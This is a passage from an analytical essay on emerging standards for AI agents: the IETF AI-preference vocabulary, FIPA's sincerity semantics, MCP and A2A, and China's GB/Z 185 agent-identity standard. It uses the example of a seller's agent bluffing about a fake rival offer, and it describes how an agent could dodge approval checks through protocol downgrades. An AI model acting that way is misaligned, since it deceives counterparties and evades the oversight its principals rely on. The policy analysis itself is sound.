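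Without an agreed definition, whoever can enforce one makes the decision. Cloudflare sorts bots into those that build search indexes, those that act for a person in real time and those that collect training data. Since September 15, 2026, it has by default blocked the last two kinds from pages with advertisements on domains that newly join its network. ChatGPT-User falls into the second group, regardless of OpenAI's position on robots.txt. A crawler that serves both search and training, such as Googlebot, is subject to the strictest rule that applies to any of its functions. This is a gateway in the sense used here, and it is more robust than a text file because a bot cannot simply ignore it. Site owners can change the settings, but Cloudflare defined the categories, and the agents' users had no vote on them.

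### Adding words for permitted uses

An owner may let a bot load a page but object to how the page is used afterward. The IETF set up its AI Preferences group in January 2025 to give owners a way to express that. StandICT.eu's *IETF AI Preferences Working Group* lists the group's planned deliverables: a vocabulary of preferences, ways to attach them to content (through robots.txt, for example) and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. The group's chairs wanted a floor, and wrote in the IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025) that a tight schedule forced them to aim for "a minimal standard" and not "a vast framework that takes years to define". They planned to submit the standard in August 2025, and warned that the preferences would have no technical enforcement and no legal force of their own.

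The categories in the vocabulary have changed several times since:

| Version | Categories of use |
|---|---|
| September 2025, last call | Automated processing (includes all the others), AI training, generative AI training, search |
| October 2025, after Zürich | Automated processing (disputed), foundation model production, AI output, search |
| December 2025 | Foundation model production, search |
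| August 2026 | AI model training, search |
| September 2026 | AI training, AI use, search |

Open Future (2026), a policy organization whose Paul Keller co-edits the vocabulary, reports that a July 2025 meeting in London left two early disputes unresolved. Participants had not settled whether one category should include all the others, or whether to add a category for inference, meaning the use of content by a finished model. The chairs judged there was enough agreement to proceed, and in September they issued a last call, the group's final check for objections. Several participants objected to the whole approach. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* records that the deadline then moved by a year, to August 2026.

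In October the group met in Zürich and tried another approach. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes it as a shift from what goes into a system to what comes out. AI developers that also run search engines supported this shift. A site owner could refuse to let its pages be used for training large general-purpose models, or for AI-generated answers, and still have them appear in search results with a link and a verbatim excerpt.

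This lasted about a month. According to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account that is not the official record, the group acknowledged at its November meeting in Montreal that it was "back to square one". Participants found the category for AI output too broad, partly because one agent may pass content to another and nobody could say where the first developer's obligation ends. Any norm about information use would have the same problem once the hotel's agent deals with a seller's agent.

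Participants argued most sharply about the category for all automated processing. Supporters wanted it to cover unforeseen uses, so that owners would not have to list each one. Opponents feared that it would also catch screen readers, captioning and other tools that people with disabilities rely on. The participants could not settle this small-scale version of the choice between a floor and a full code. By December, the editors had dropped both that category and the one for AI output. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) also barred later extensions from adding a category broader than the existing ones. This limit resembled the closed list in the union model described earlier, but the August 2026 draft no longer contained it.

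The IETF (2026) minutes of a March meeting describe the new goal as a "Minimum Viable Product". An AI-generated summary of the same meeting, the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), reports that the editors had also removed exceptions for search, but the drafts before and after the meeting both have a search category. In April, in Toronto, the group separated access from use. Robots.txt and access controls would govern whether a bot may fetch a page, and the vocabulary would cover only how the page is used afterward. A poll there favored a broad definition of AI training, but later drafts narrowed it again to models that generate content.

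The August 2026 draft had two categories and a notice in capitals that its contents did not reflect consensus. In September, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, kept the notice and added a third category, AI use. Under that draft, the towel supplier could publish

```
train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

This statement would tell developers not to train generative models on the site's pages or feed the pages to such models, while still allowing search engines to list them. A search engine could also train its own ranking models on the pages, provided it used those models for nothing else. Recipients are free to ignore the statement. If two statements about a page conflict, the refusal takes precedence, although a contract between the parties can override it. If a category is missing, the preference is unknown, and each developer or country may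 choose a default.

The AI use category exempts material "directly provided by the user". The refusal applies if the hotel's agent finds the supplier's page on its own, but the draft leaves open whether it applies when the hotel manager pastes the address into the chat. The group's disagreement about pages that a person asked for has therefore recurred in the vocabulary that was supposed to improve on robots.txt. In Toronto, one participant had already warned that users could get around a site's controls by pasting addresses.

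The group had sessions scheduled at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November 2026. About a week before the meeting, the group's mailing list archive held 1,589 messages (IETF, 2026). One of the newest was a poll about another meeting in February 2027.

### A technique or a purpose

One objection from the failed last call matters for any rule about AI agents. As the chairs explain it in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the objection is that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so a preference about whether somebody may use AI on a page is like a preference about whether they may use the Python programming language.

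Suppose the towel supplier wants to keep its text out of chatbot answers and refuses "AI". Search engines use AI at many stages, and some train models to rank pages. An engine that took the refusal literally would have to drop the supplier or handle its pages with older methods. The supplier would lose customers it never meant to turn away, and a developer who later found a better way to translate the pages would not be allowed to use it. A ban on "AI" therefore hinders innovation, and does so more as AI spreads into ordinary software. A rule about purposes lets developers choose their tools, as long as they use the pages in ways the owner accepts.

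Purposes are harder to define, though. In Toronto, some participants worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer trains a model for a permitted purpose and later uses it to generate text. The meaning of "search" also keeps changing. The current draft is meant to describe observable outcomes, such as whether a result links to its source, yet two of its three categories still depend on whether a generative model is involved. For agent norms, the objection favors a rule like "be able to show what the agent did" over one that prescribes a type of logging software. But the advice has limits, because a norm on stop orders needs a shared message format, which is itself a technique.

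### What a thin floor leaves publishers

Publishers say that a vocabulary limited to training and search leaves out the use that hurts them most, which is AI answers. In the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), two participants argued that bots fetching pages for these answers are replacing ordinary search traffic. Small publishers then get fewer visitors, and some see their names attached to errors, such as recipes that an AI has combined from several sources. The IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026) records that participants at an earlier meeting that spring called AI summaries and answers the central issue.

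Robots.txt is a poor substitute because it can only keep a bot out altogether. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The IETF's March minutes record a related fear that publishers who refuse AI training will disappear from search results. Some participants saw this as an imbalance of power. Small blogs depend more on what the floor contains because, unlike large publishers, they usually can't negotiate a license that overrides the general preferences.

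This is a good argument that the present floor covers too little for publishers, but it is less clear that everyone should want it to cover more. Other participants answered that controlling what people do with published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web, and that readers' interests deserve as much weight as those of publishers and AI companies. Several thought a technical body should not make that choice at all. The participants are also a narrow group. EDRLab, a digital publishing organization, reports that most are Americans with a web background and that remote participation is difficult for non-native English speakers.

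A comprehensive code could give publishers what they ask for, and it could settle whether an assistant that fetches one page for one person counts as a robot. Such a code would probably be very hard to agree on, since the IETF group's members have spent almost two years on a handful of yes-or-no preferences. A legislature might find it easier, because it can decide by majority vote, while the IETF relies on consensus among volunteers. Part of the dispute is also about who gets visitors and money, and a shorter list of rules would not settle that.

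A voluntary floor becomes harder to negotiate if one large jurisdiction might make it compulsory. At the Montreal meeting, one participant argued that the European Commission would probably treat the finished vocabulary as binding through the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Keller disputed that EU law makes any of it mandatory. Participants who believe the vocabulary will become binding have reason to fight over every definition, even though the document lets anyone ignore the preferences it describes.

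## Agent communication: the complete FIPA code and the thinner protocols that followed

Robots.txt began as one short rule that people later tried to extend, whereas an earlier generation of agent engineers tried to write a complete standard from the start. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and research groups founded in Switzerland in 1996, set out to standardize the messages agents exchange, their order and their meaning. Its members worked long before language models, but they had in mind a situation like the hotel's, in which programs with different owners do business with each other.

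FIPA's standards were voluntary and agents could use only the parts they needed, so the standards were not full harmonization in the strict sense. They are still probably the closest anyone has come to writing a complete code for conversations between agents.

### Message types, sequences and meanings

FIPA defined 22 message types, including inform, request, propose, refuse and not-understood. Each message has labeled fields, such as the sender, the receiver and the content. One field names an ontology, a vocabulary that defines the terms in the content.

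FIPA also defined standard message sequences. In the contract net, a buyer's agent sends several sellers a call for proposals with a deadline. Each seller proposes or refuses, the buyer accepts or rejects each proposal, and each winning seller later reports the result or a failure. The sequence defines which replies an agent can expect at each point.

Finally, FIPA defined the meaning of each message type in formal logic, in terms of what the sender and receiver believe and intend, and it was these definitions that contained a rule of conduct.

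### What it takes to "inform"

Suppose a German towel supplier's agent tells the hotel's agent that another buyer has offered €12 per towel:

```
(inform
  :sender   (agent-identifier :name seller)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name hotel))
  :content  "((rival-offer towel 12))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology textile-trade)
```

Write $s$ for the seller's agent, $h$ for the hotel's agent and $\varphi$ for the claim about the rival offer. $B_s\varphi$ means that $s$ believes $\varphi$. FIPA allows $s$ to send this message only if

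$$B_s\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg B_s\big(\mathit{Bif}_h\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_h\varphi\big)$$

The first half requires the seller's agent to believe what it says. In the second half, $\mathit{Bif}_h\varphi$ means that the hotel's agent believes either $\varphi$ or its negation, and $\mathit{Uif}_h\varphi$ means that it at least leans one way. The seller's agent must not think that either is true. The definition also gives the sender's intended effect, $B_h\varphi$, which means that the hotel's agent believes $\varphi$, although that agent is free to disbelieve the message.

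If the seller's agent knows there is no rival offer, the message breaks the standard. The definition of "inform" therefore includes the fifth of the hotel's eight norms, no bluffing, at least for bluffs that state something false.

Even an honest agent breaks the second condition when it repeats itself, because by then it should expect the receiver to have a view. FIPA provided two more message types for such cases: confirm, for a receiver that is unsure of something true, and disconfirm, for one that believes or leans toward something false. A sender therefore has to work out what the receiver believes before it can choose the right message type.

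### Who could check

In *Agent Communication Languages* (1998), Munindar Singh objected that this made the standard private when it needed to be public. Outsiders can see messages but not beliefs, so if the hotel complains that the seller's agent was insincere, nobody can settle the matter by comparing the message with the definition. Singh also observed that agents from different vendors still could not talk to each other in practice. He proposed defining messages by the social commitments they create, so that "inform" commits the seller to the truth of the claim. A judge would then ask whether the rival offer existed, which may be hard to find out but does not require knowing what the agent believed.

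Michael Wooldridge's *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998) made a stronger objection. Even someone with an agent's complete source code cannot test it against FIPA's definition, because there is no accepted way to say what an arbitrary program believes. FIPA's 1997 specification had conceded that demonstrating conformity was an unsolved problem. Wooldridge showed that a standard can avoid the problem by defining knowledge through the states a program can be in, but anyone testing the agent would still need its program, which a towel supplier has little reason to hand over to a hotel in Chile.

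These arguments show that FIPA's honesty rule was useless for conformance testing, not that such a rule is always useless. Fraud law also depends on what people believed, which courts infer afterward from letters, records and behavior. But courts can demand evidence and punish people. FIPA had no one to do either, so its rule depended on the programmers' goodwill.

### What developers kept

Developers adopted the first two layers. JADE, a free toolkit from Telecom Italia's research laboratory, implemented the message format and the standard sequences, and researchers used it widely. A programmer using JADE can label any message "inform", and the software does not check whether the agent believes what the message says. A few groups experimented with the formal meanings, but most treated the message types as convenient labels.

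FIPA promoted 25 of its specifications to standards in December 2002, and in 2005 it became a committee of the IEEE, the engineering association. By then most companies were connecting their systems with ordinary web technology. It is hard to say how much the belief-based meanings of FIPA's messages contributed to this, because few businesses had autonomous agents to connect at the time and a simpler standard might have failed as well.

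The 25 standards included rules for wireless devices but no security specification. As a result, agents had no standard way to prove who had sent a message, the second norm on the hotel's list, although the code defined sincerity in modal logic. A comprehensive code covers the problems its writers thought about, which in FIPA's case were mostly problems of meaning.

### MCP and A2A

The protocols that today's agents use guarantee far less. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. Both now belong to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which A2A joined in August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

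MCP connects an AI application to tools and data. It sets the format a program uses to list its functions and the format the application uses to call them. The program describes each function in ordinary language, and the model uses the description to decide when to call it. Features that only some people need, such as interactive screens, go into optional extensions.

The November 2025 version of MCP's specification tells applications to get the user's consent before calling a tool, but notes that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. It also tells them not to rely on a tool's labels, such as "read-only", unless they trust the source. Lane (2026) reports in *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* that MCP's developers turned their working group on agents into an interest group in October 2026. MCP's interest groups discuss problems and leave drafting solutions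 to working groups.

A2A lets one agent delegate work to another that somebody else runs. It fixes how an agent describes itself, how the two exchange messages and which stages a task can go through. An agent's reasoning, memory and tools stay hidden from the other side. A2A avoids the objection to FIPA because it does not define anything in terms of beliefs. Anyone can write an extension, such as one for payments, and an agent can refuse to deal with others that do not support it. The specification's rules on conduct are mostly about security, such as encrypting traffic and checking credentials.

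A2A is not yet a worldwide floor. Only 5 of 22 AI firms use it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*.

### Buying towels through A2A

Here is how the hotel's agent might order towels from the German supplier's agent under version 1.0 of A2A:

1. The hotel's agent downloads the supplier's agent card, a file at a standard web address. It lists what the supplier's agent can do, where to reach it, which credentials it wants and which extensions it supports. The supplier may sign the card cryptographically but does not have to.
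2. The hotel's agent obtains the credentials by some other route, because A2A does not issue them.
3. It sends a message asking for 400 white bath towels. The supplier's agent opens a task, gives it an identifier and marks it as working.
4. The supplier's agent needs to know whether to deliver to the port or the hotel. It marks the task "input required" and waits for the answer.
5. It mentions that another buyer has offered €12 per towel. A2A delivers this as text, like any other sentence.
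6. The hotel's agent agrees to pay €13. The supplier's agent marks the task as completed and attaches an order confirmation.

The hotel's agent could have asked to cancel the task before the last step. The supplier's agent should then try to stop it, but A2A does not guarantee success.

| Norm | What A2A does | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say that it is an AI | Carries, for the supplier only | The card describes an agent. A2A labels the hotel's messages "user", whether a person or an AI wrote them |
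| 2. Prove identity and principal | Enforces in part | The supplier's agent checks whatever credentials its card asks for, which may be none. Nothing requires them to name the principal |
| 3. Obey an authenticated stop order | Carries | The hotel's agent can ask to cancel its own task. A2A has no command for an outside authority |
| 4. Respect a refusal of access | Enforces in part | The supplier's agent can turn away a request, but the hotel's agent can still try the supplier's website |
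| 5. Do not bluff | Ignores | The false offer is valid text |
| 6. Keep logs | Ignores | Task identifiers make it easier to match two logs if both sides kept them |
| 7. Ask a human above a spending limit | Ignores | A task can wait while the hotel's agent asks the manager, but A2A does not know the limit |
| 8. Refuse banned goods | Ignores | The supplier's agent may reject a task for any reason |

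For both norms that A2A partly enforces, the supplier's agent can check compliance on the spot and refuse to proceed. But during the sale, the supplier can't observe whether the hotel keeps its logs for 12 months, and the hotel can't observe a bluff. This is Singh's point again, and it probably applies to any communication protocol. If a floor includes norms that agents can't check during the interaction, their enforcement has to come from elsewhere, such as audits, certificates or liability.

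A2A also mostly protects the two parties to the task. It offers no protection to a third party harmed by the transaction, such as a neighbor affected by the hotel's cleaning chemicals.

### The vote in Vienna

In *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* (2026), Greg Wood, who works for the IETF's administrative body, described a rush of "competing, overlapping protocols" for agents. On July 23, 2026, the IETF held a session in Vienna to discuss whether to form a working group on agent communication, under the name agentproto. China has been writing its own national standard.

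In January the plan included a protocol for agents to collaborate, probably based on A2A, according to an email by Raggett (2026). By July the main planned product was a session protocol that MCP, A2A and others could run on top of. It would keep a long interaction coherent while agents exchange voice, text and files and people change their minds. In the organizers' example, a business traveler says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and every agent involved has to learn which part of the job to stop. A second document, called the framework, would describe how this protocol fits with existing standards for identity, authorization and discovery.

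IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI agent, gives the results of several shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
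| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you help write or review documents? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

If the same 210 or so people answered both questions, at least 68 of them wanted the group but rejected its scope. These positions are compatible because a group can form around a revised charter, but the people who rejected the scope did not all want the same revision.

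Some participants wanted a smaller protocol. One asked for the minimum set of building blocks needed for the genuinely new features to work, which is close to Beck's advice on shared layers. Another suggested that the protocol carry only a few general facts about the context, plus pointers to data it does not try to interpret, because a group trying to standardize the structure of everyone's context would never finish. Several people wanted to drop the framework, and one recalled an earlier framework that arguably nobody ever deployed.

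Others doubted that developers would use the result. MCP was about to remove sessions from its own protocol, and A2A already had an identifier for related tasks. A participant asked why those communities would rebuild on top of something from the IETF. The nine people who proposed the session in Krishnan (2026), *Agent Communication Protocols*, came from network companies such as Cisco, Huawei and Nokia, along with Alibaba, China Mobile and the call-center firm Five9. None worked for Anthropic or Google, though someone from MCP had proposed a change to the charter.

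A third set of objections was that the scope was too narrow. The proposed charter, reproduced in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), excluded "standardization of agent behavior, decision-making, or planning semantics", so a rule like FIPA's on sincerity would be out of scope. It also excluded the behavioral security of agents, except that the protocol could let an agent ask a user for confirmation. One participant objected that the protocol should at least provide signals to help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls. Another pointed out that credentials expire and that audit records are of little use unless they identify a lasting owner who is responsible for the agent. A third participant wanted the charter to cover revocation, because sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent can no longer be reached. These gaps correspond to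 the second and third norms on the hotel's list.

Far more people offered to write and review documents than to implement them, though fewer people answered the question about implementation, which the chairs added during the session. FIPA also always had enough people to write specifications.

The shows of hands were not binding. The chairs sent the dispute over scope to a new mailing list, with no date for a decision. The IETF met again in San Francisco on November 14–20, but it is unclear whether the group had an agreed charter by then.

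### Guesswork and weaker modes

A thin protocol leaves a lot to interpretation. When the supplier's agent marks the towel order as completed, it may mean that it has reserved the towels, charged the hotel or shipped the order. Language models are good at guessing the meaning from context, which is one reason MCP and A2A can work without FIPA's formal definitions. But two models can guess differently, and neither protocol would register an error. A shared vocabulary for textile orders would help. FIPA messages had an ontology field where agents could name one, but FIPA left most vocabularies for others to write, as A2A leaves them to extensions.

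Optional features create a different problem. Suppose an extension lets the hotel's agent attach proof that a manager approved the purchase. If 90% of buyers' agents and 90% of sellers' agents support it, independently of each other, both sides have it in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of dealings. In the other 19%, they can only trade without the proof. Sellers who insist on it lose sales to buyers whose agents don't support it. If sellers don't insist, a buyer's agent can avoid the check by claiming not to support the extension.

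Engineers call the general form of this risk a downgrade. Two programs that support several versions or options usually begin by agreeing on one. A dishonest party, or someone who can alter messages in transit, may make it look as if only a weaker option is available. The programs then follow the protocol correctly but get less protection than they could have had. This has been a recurring problem for the standard for encrypting web traffic. The usual defenses are to authenticate the negotiation itself, to refuse anything below a fixed minimum and to retire old versions. The last two also shut out honest agents with old software, so they hinder innovation, and this would mostly affect small firms that update slowly.

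A full code with a single mode would prevent downgrades only until it was revised, as every code eventually must be. While the old and new versions are both in use, a downgrade to the old one is possible.

### How a shared core hardens

Version 1.0 of A2A was a modest revision that removed the field naming each message's type and changed the status "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The Agentic AI Foundation's guide *A2A v1.0* warns developers that the change affects every program they wrote to read these messages. A2A could make this change in 2026 because relatively few companies depended on it. If every hotel and towel supplier in the world used the protocol, renaming a status would be difficult, and changing the meaning of a stop order would be much harder.

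RFC 9170 (2021), from the Internet Architecture Board, a body that advises the IETF, explains why deployed protocols resist change. Protocols reserve extension points for future additions, but if nobody uses them, developers write software that handles only the values they have seen, and the extension points stop working. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, had a version number for this purpose. Many servers dropped the connection when they received an unfamiliar number, so TLS 1.3 keeps the old number in place and announces the new version elsewhere in the message.

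RFC 9413 (2023) criticizes the old advice that programs should tolerate other programs' mistakes. Tolerance keeps systems running in the short term, but if every program accepts a faulty message, developers have no reason to fix the program that sent it, and new programs must accept the fault too. Over time, the mistakes become part of the standard in practice. The RFC favors strict error handling and continued maintenance of the specification. Agents built on language models may be especially prone to this problem, since they can make sense of almost any malformed message and carry on.

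Developers can misread both thin and complete designs, and later generations may need to revise them. FIPA's 22 message types and formal definitions would have given developers more to misread and later generations more to revise. A thin core has fewer parts, but more software relies on each one, and some of the most important rules end up in extensions that may get little use.

Most agents, for example, will rarely or never receive a genuine stop order from a foreign authority, so stop orders are the kind of feature that RFC 9170 predicts will fail when someone needs it. The RFC recommends using such mechanisms regularly and, where real use is rare, sending harmless dummy values to reveal early which software can't handle them. For agents, that would mean regular, unannounced drills in which an authorized tester briefly halts some of them across borders. Countries that include stop orders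 in a floor would have to agree on the drills as well as the message format.

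## China's seven-part national standard for connecting agents

Unlike A2A, which leaves agents to get their credentials elsewhere, China's national standard for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, covers credentials, the registration that comes before them and most of what two agents do together afterward. The catalogue entry for its second part, *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), is dated May 22, 2026, and officials presented the whole series at a press conference on June 26. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes the series as China's first national standard on agent connectivity.

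The standard is part of a wider policy. On May 8, China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued opinions on how agents should develop. One of their aims was to put key national standards into practice, including those for connecting agents. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, explained the opinions in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

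### The seven parts

The fullest official explanation in English is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), which describes the parts as follows:

| Part | Subject | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architecture | The roles in the system and how they fit together |
| 2 | Identity code | The format, assignment and management of each agent's code |
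| 3 | Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication |
| 4 | Description | How an agent's capabilities are described, published and updated |
| 5 | Discovery | How agents find one another |
| 6 | Interaction | Exchanges between two agents, within a group, or a mixture |
| 7 | Tool use | The steps and data formats for calling outside tools |

The architecture has five domains. The first consists of users, who set tasks and receive results, and the second consists of the agents that carry out those tasks. The third issues and checks identities. The fourth stores descriptions, helps agents find each other and routes messages between them. The fifth holds the tools. The Chinese design gives intermediary service providers a much larger role than A2A does, since A2A lets two agents interact directly.

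### From registration to revocation

Suppose a Chinese manufacturer has sold the hotel its dishwasher and wants its sales agent to arrange the shipping. The steps below follow the ministry's explanation, but the dishwasher and the freight company are only illustrations.

1. The manufacturer applies to an identity registration provider, which verifies the agent.
2. The provider opens an account for the agent, assigns it an identity code that no other agent has, and issues its credentials.
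3. The manufacturer registers and publishes a description of what the agent can do, such as quoting prices and booking freight.
4. The agent searches for a partner and finds a freight company's agent, which has a code of its own.
5. Each agent authenticates the other before they interact. The results also determine what each may access.
6. The two agents agree on a pickup date. The sales agent calls an outside tool, perhaps the warehouse's stock database, and a customs broker's agent may join to form a group.
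7. If the manufacturer changes the agent, the registration can be updated. If the agent misbehaves, its registration can be suspended, and later either reactivated or revoked.

The last step partly fills a gap in the thinner protocols, because someone in China would have the authority to cancel an agent's identity, at least if the agent is registered.

Revocation is weaker than a stop order, though. An agent with a revoked credential fails its next identity check, but the orders it has already placed still stand, and it can keep operating wherever nobody checks. The effect of revocation therefore depends largely on how often agents must prove their identity. In the split-identity system that He and colleagues describe, services that require accountability check a credential at every call, so a revocation takes effect at the next one. If agents check each other only at the start of a task,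 a faulty agent could finish a long job after losing its credentials. The ministry requires authentication before an interaction but does not mention how often agents must repeat it or who may order a revocation.

The ministry also does not explain whether temporary helpers need their own codes. Each code belongs to exactly one agent, but an agent may start a dozen helpers for a few seconds each. In He and colleagues' system, some helpers inherit their parent agent's registration. A valid registration can also identify the wrong person. He and colleagues point out that a straw principal, someone who lends their name to an agent that another person controls, is a definite legal person but not the one responsible.

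It is unclear how the two Chinese systems will fit together. The split-identity system gives each agent an address from the body that manages China's internet domain names, so an agent might have both an address and an identity code. The two are compatible in principle, because a code can identify an agent without revealing its principal.

### Guidance now, a mandate later

The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows its legal force. GB alone means mandatory, GB/T means recommended, and GB/Z means a guiding technical document. So no company has to follow GB/Z 185 today, although a large platform or a government buyer could make it a condition of doing business.

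SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, summarizes the June press conference in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. The standards administration plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory once it has recruited pilot organizations and collected enough feedback from real use, but it gave no date. It also wants to bring forward standards on auditing agents and on trading by agents, though SESEC could not tell whether those will be mandatory.

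The conversion had not formally begun by the following day. On June 27 the administration, 国家标准委 (2026), ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, none of which covers identity codes. One sets basic security requirements for agent applications, with a deadline of 18 months, or about the end of 2027. It is the only one of the 29 with a planned English edition. Foreign developers may therefore face a compulsory security standard before a compulsory identity code.

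A recommended standard can become mandatory quickly. The same list includes a mandatory standard on fitting orthopedic braces, due within 12 months, which will replace a recommended one from 2024.

Officials are deliberately issuing guidance first so they can build agreement among companies quickly and correct the rules before anyone has to obey them. FIPA had no comparable stage with large pilots and state backing. But according to SESEC, the administration also wants standards to lead innovation rather than follow industry. FIPA's experience suggests this is risky, because engineers who write a standard before many people use agents have to guess which problems will matter. The pilots will help only if the administration is willing to drop parts of the standard that work badly.

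### Counting the drafters and the codes

Sources differ on how many organizations took part, and even on how many standards there are, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80 | Organizations behind a 2025 initiative to develop and share agent protocols | Science and Technology Daily |
| More than 70 | "Key enterprises" that the ministry had organized to write the standard | Industry ministry |
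| More than 30 | Companies, universities and institutes that developed it jointly | Science and Technology Daily |
| 28 | First pilot organizations, approved by December 2025 | Science and Technology Daily |
| More than 2,000 | Identity codes issued by July 23, 2026 | State television |

The Science and Technology Daily figures come from *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026). The article relies heavily on a spokesperson for Inspur, a software company that helped write the standard. The 28 pilots are Inspur and 27 other organizations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom.

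The first and fourth rows describe what happened before the standard came out, so they don't conflict with anything. The second and third are harder to reconcile, because the figure that includes universities is lower than the one that mentions only enterprises. Perhaps the ministry counted everyone who contributed to any part and the newspaper counted only the main drafters, but neither explains its method. The safest reading is probably that more than 70 took part in some way.

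The headline of the same article announces eight standards, but the text lists only seven subjects. The ministry and SESEC both list seven numbered parts, so seven is almost certainly right.

第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) attributes the figure for codes to state television. The codes were the first batch, issued at a ceremony to agents in key industries. Two thousand is enough for a trial, but it is little evidence of whether registration would work for millions of agents, many of them short-lived.

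### Complete about connections, nearly silent on conduct

GB/Z 185 covers the whole chain of interconnection. A company that follows all seven parts does not have to look elsewhere for an identity scheme, directory or tool protocol, and every agent's identity code comes from one hierarchical system. In the terms of Beck's hourglass theorem, this is a strong specification. People can build more on top of it than on A2A alone, because they can assume every agent has passed verification. Fewer countries could support it, because each would need registration providers that the others trust.

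The standard falls short of full harmonization as defined here, since it applies in one country and its subjects cover only some of the hotel's eight norms. Two of its seven parts are devoted to proof of identity. Access control supports a seller's right to refuse, and the officials' emphasis on traceability should make it easier to match an agent's logs with its actions. None of the seven parts is about honesty or bargaining, and the ministry mentions neither spending limits nor banned goods. The freight company's agent could invent a rival customer and still follow every step above. The planned standard on trading might deal with this. FIPA's code, by contrast, covered sincerity but not security.

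### The official case for a separate standard

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology argues that agents from different vendors have no common way to identify themselves, describe what they can do or find each other. It says companies therefore spend too much adapting one system to another. In the ministry's view, MCP and A2A do not reflect a consensus or fully meet the industry's needs. Officials added at the press conference that there is also no international consensus on managing agents' identities, and that China is moving to fill the gap.

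Chinese researchers had made a similar case a year before. In *ACPs*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) called existing protocols fragmented and too tied to particular scenarios. They proposed a suite of protocols for registration, discovery, interaction and tools, and demonstrated it by having agents book a restaurant. The national standard covers the same four subjects, though its drafters may not have taken them from the paper.

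The claim about consensus is hard to dispute, since engineers at the IETF's session in Vienna could not agree even on the scope of a new protocol. The claim about needs is true of identity, which A2A leaves to others. That supports adding an identity system to the existing protocols, but it doesn't obviously justify writing new rules on interaction and tools as well. Xu (2026), who works at a Chinese government research institute, takes the more modest approach. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* describes a register for agents and tools that is meant to work alongside MCP and A2A, which would keep their own rules for carrying out tasks.

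A national standard also moves fragmentation from within the country to its border. If every Chinese company adopts GB/Z 185, a Shanghai manufacturer and a Shenzhen freight company no longer need a bridge between their agents. But the hotel in Chile, whose agent uses A2A, then needs a bridge to deal with either of them. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much of a country's trade is domestic, and most of China's is.

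### How a foreign agent could take part

SESEC warns that all agents operating in China may soon need an identifier that follows Chinese standards, which would directly affect market access. The warning seems reasonable, but it rests on a plan that has no date. It is also unclear what "operating in China" would cover. A European company that runs a shopping agent for customers in Beijing surely operates there, but the hotel's agent may only send a message to a Chinese seller from a server in Chile.

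The ministry's explanation does not mention foreign agents, so the three routes below are inferences from how the system works.

**Local registration.** The hotel could register its agent with a Chinese provider and receive the same kind of code as other registered agents. This is simplest for Chinese sellers, who would have only one kind of credential to check. But the provider would need a way to verify a Chilean company, and the hotel would have to give its details to a foreign registry. If 20 countries adopted the same policy, an agent trading in all of them would need 20 registrations.

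**Recognition of home credentials.** China could accept a Chilean credential in place of a Chinese one. It would need to trust how Chile verifies agents and find out quickly when Chile revokes a credential. If Chinese services updated their lists once a day, an agent could keep trading in China for almost 24 hours after Chile revoked its credential. He and colleagues doubt that countries will agree on identity in general. They expect countries to choose different systems depending on whether companies or the state pose the greater threat to privacy, and predict that the agent economy will fragment at what they call the rule-of-law boundary. A European government might well refuse to rely on a register whose secrecy depends on the restraint of Chinese agencies, and China might refuse credentials that its own authorities cannot trace.

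A gateway run by a company registered in China could check foreign agents and vouch for them to Chinese sellers. Xu describes similar components, including gateways that let existing agents adopt a new identity scheme step by step, and suggests that separately governed networks could later connect through federation. But that project is separate from GB/Z 185, and the national standard's rule of one code per agent would complicate using a gateway. If the gateway used a single code for all its agents, sellers could not tell them apart, and revoking the code because of one bad agent would shut out the rest. If the gateway obtained a code for each agent, the agents would still be registered locally, but through an intermediary.

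The gateway is probably the cheapest of the three options for the hotel, which buys one dishwasher. A firm that trades with China every day might prefer to register.

### Taking the standard abroad

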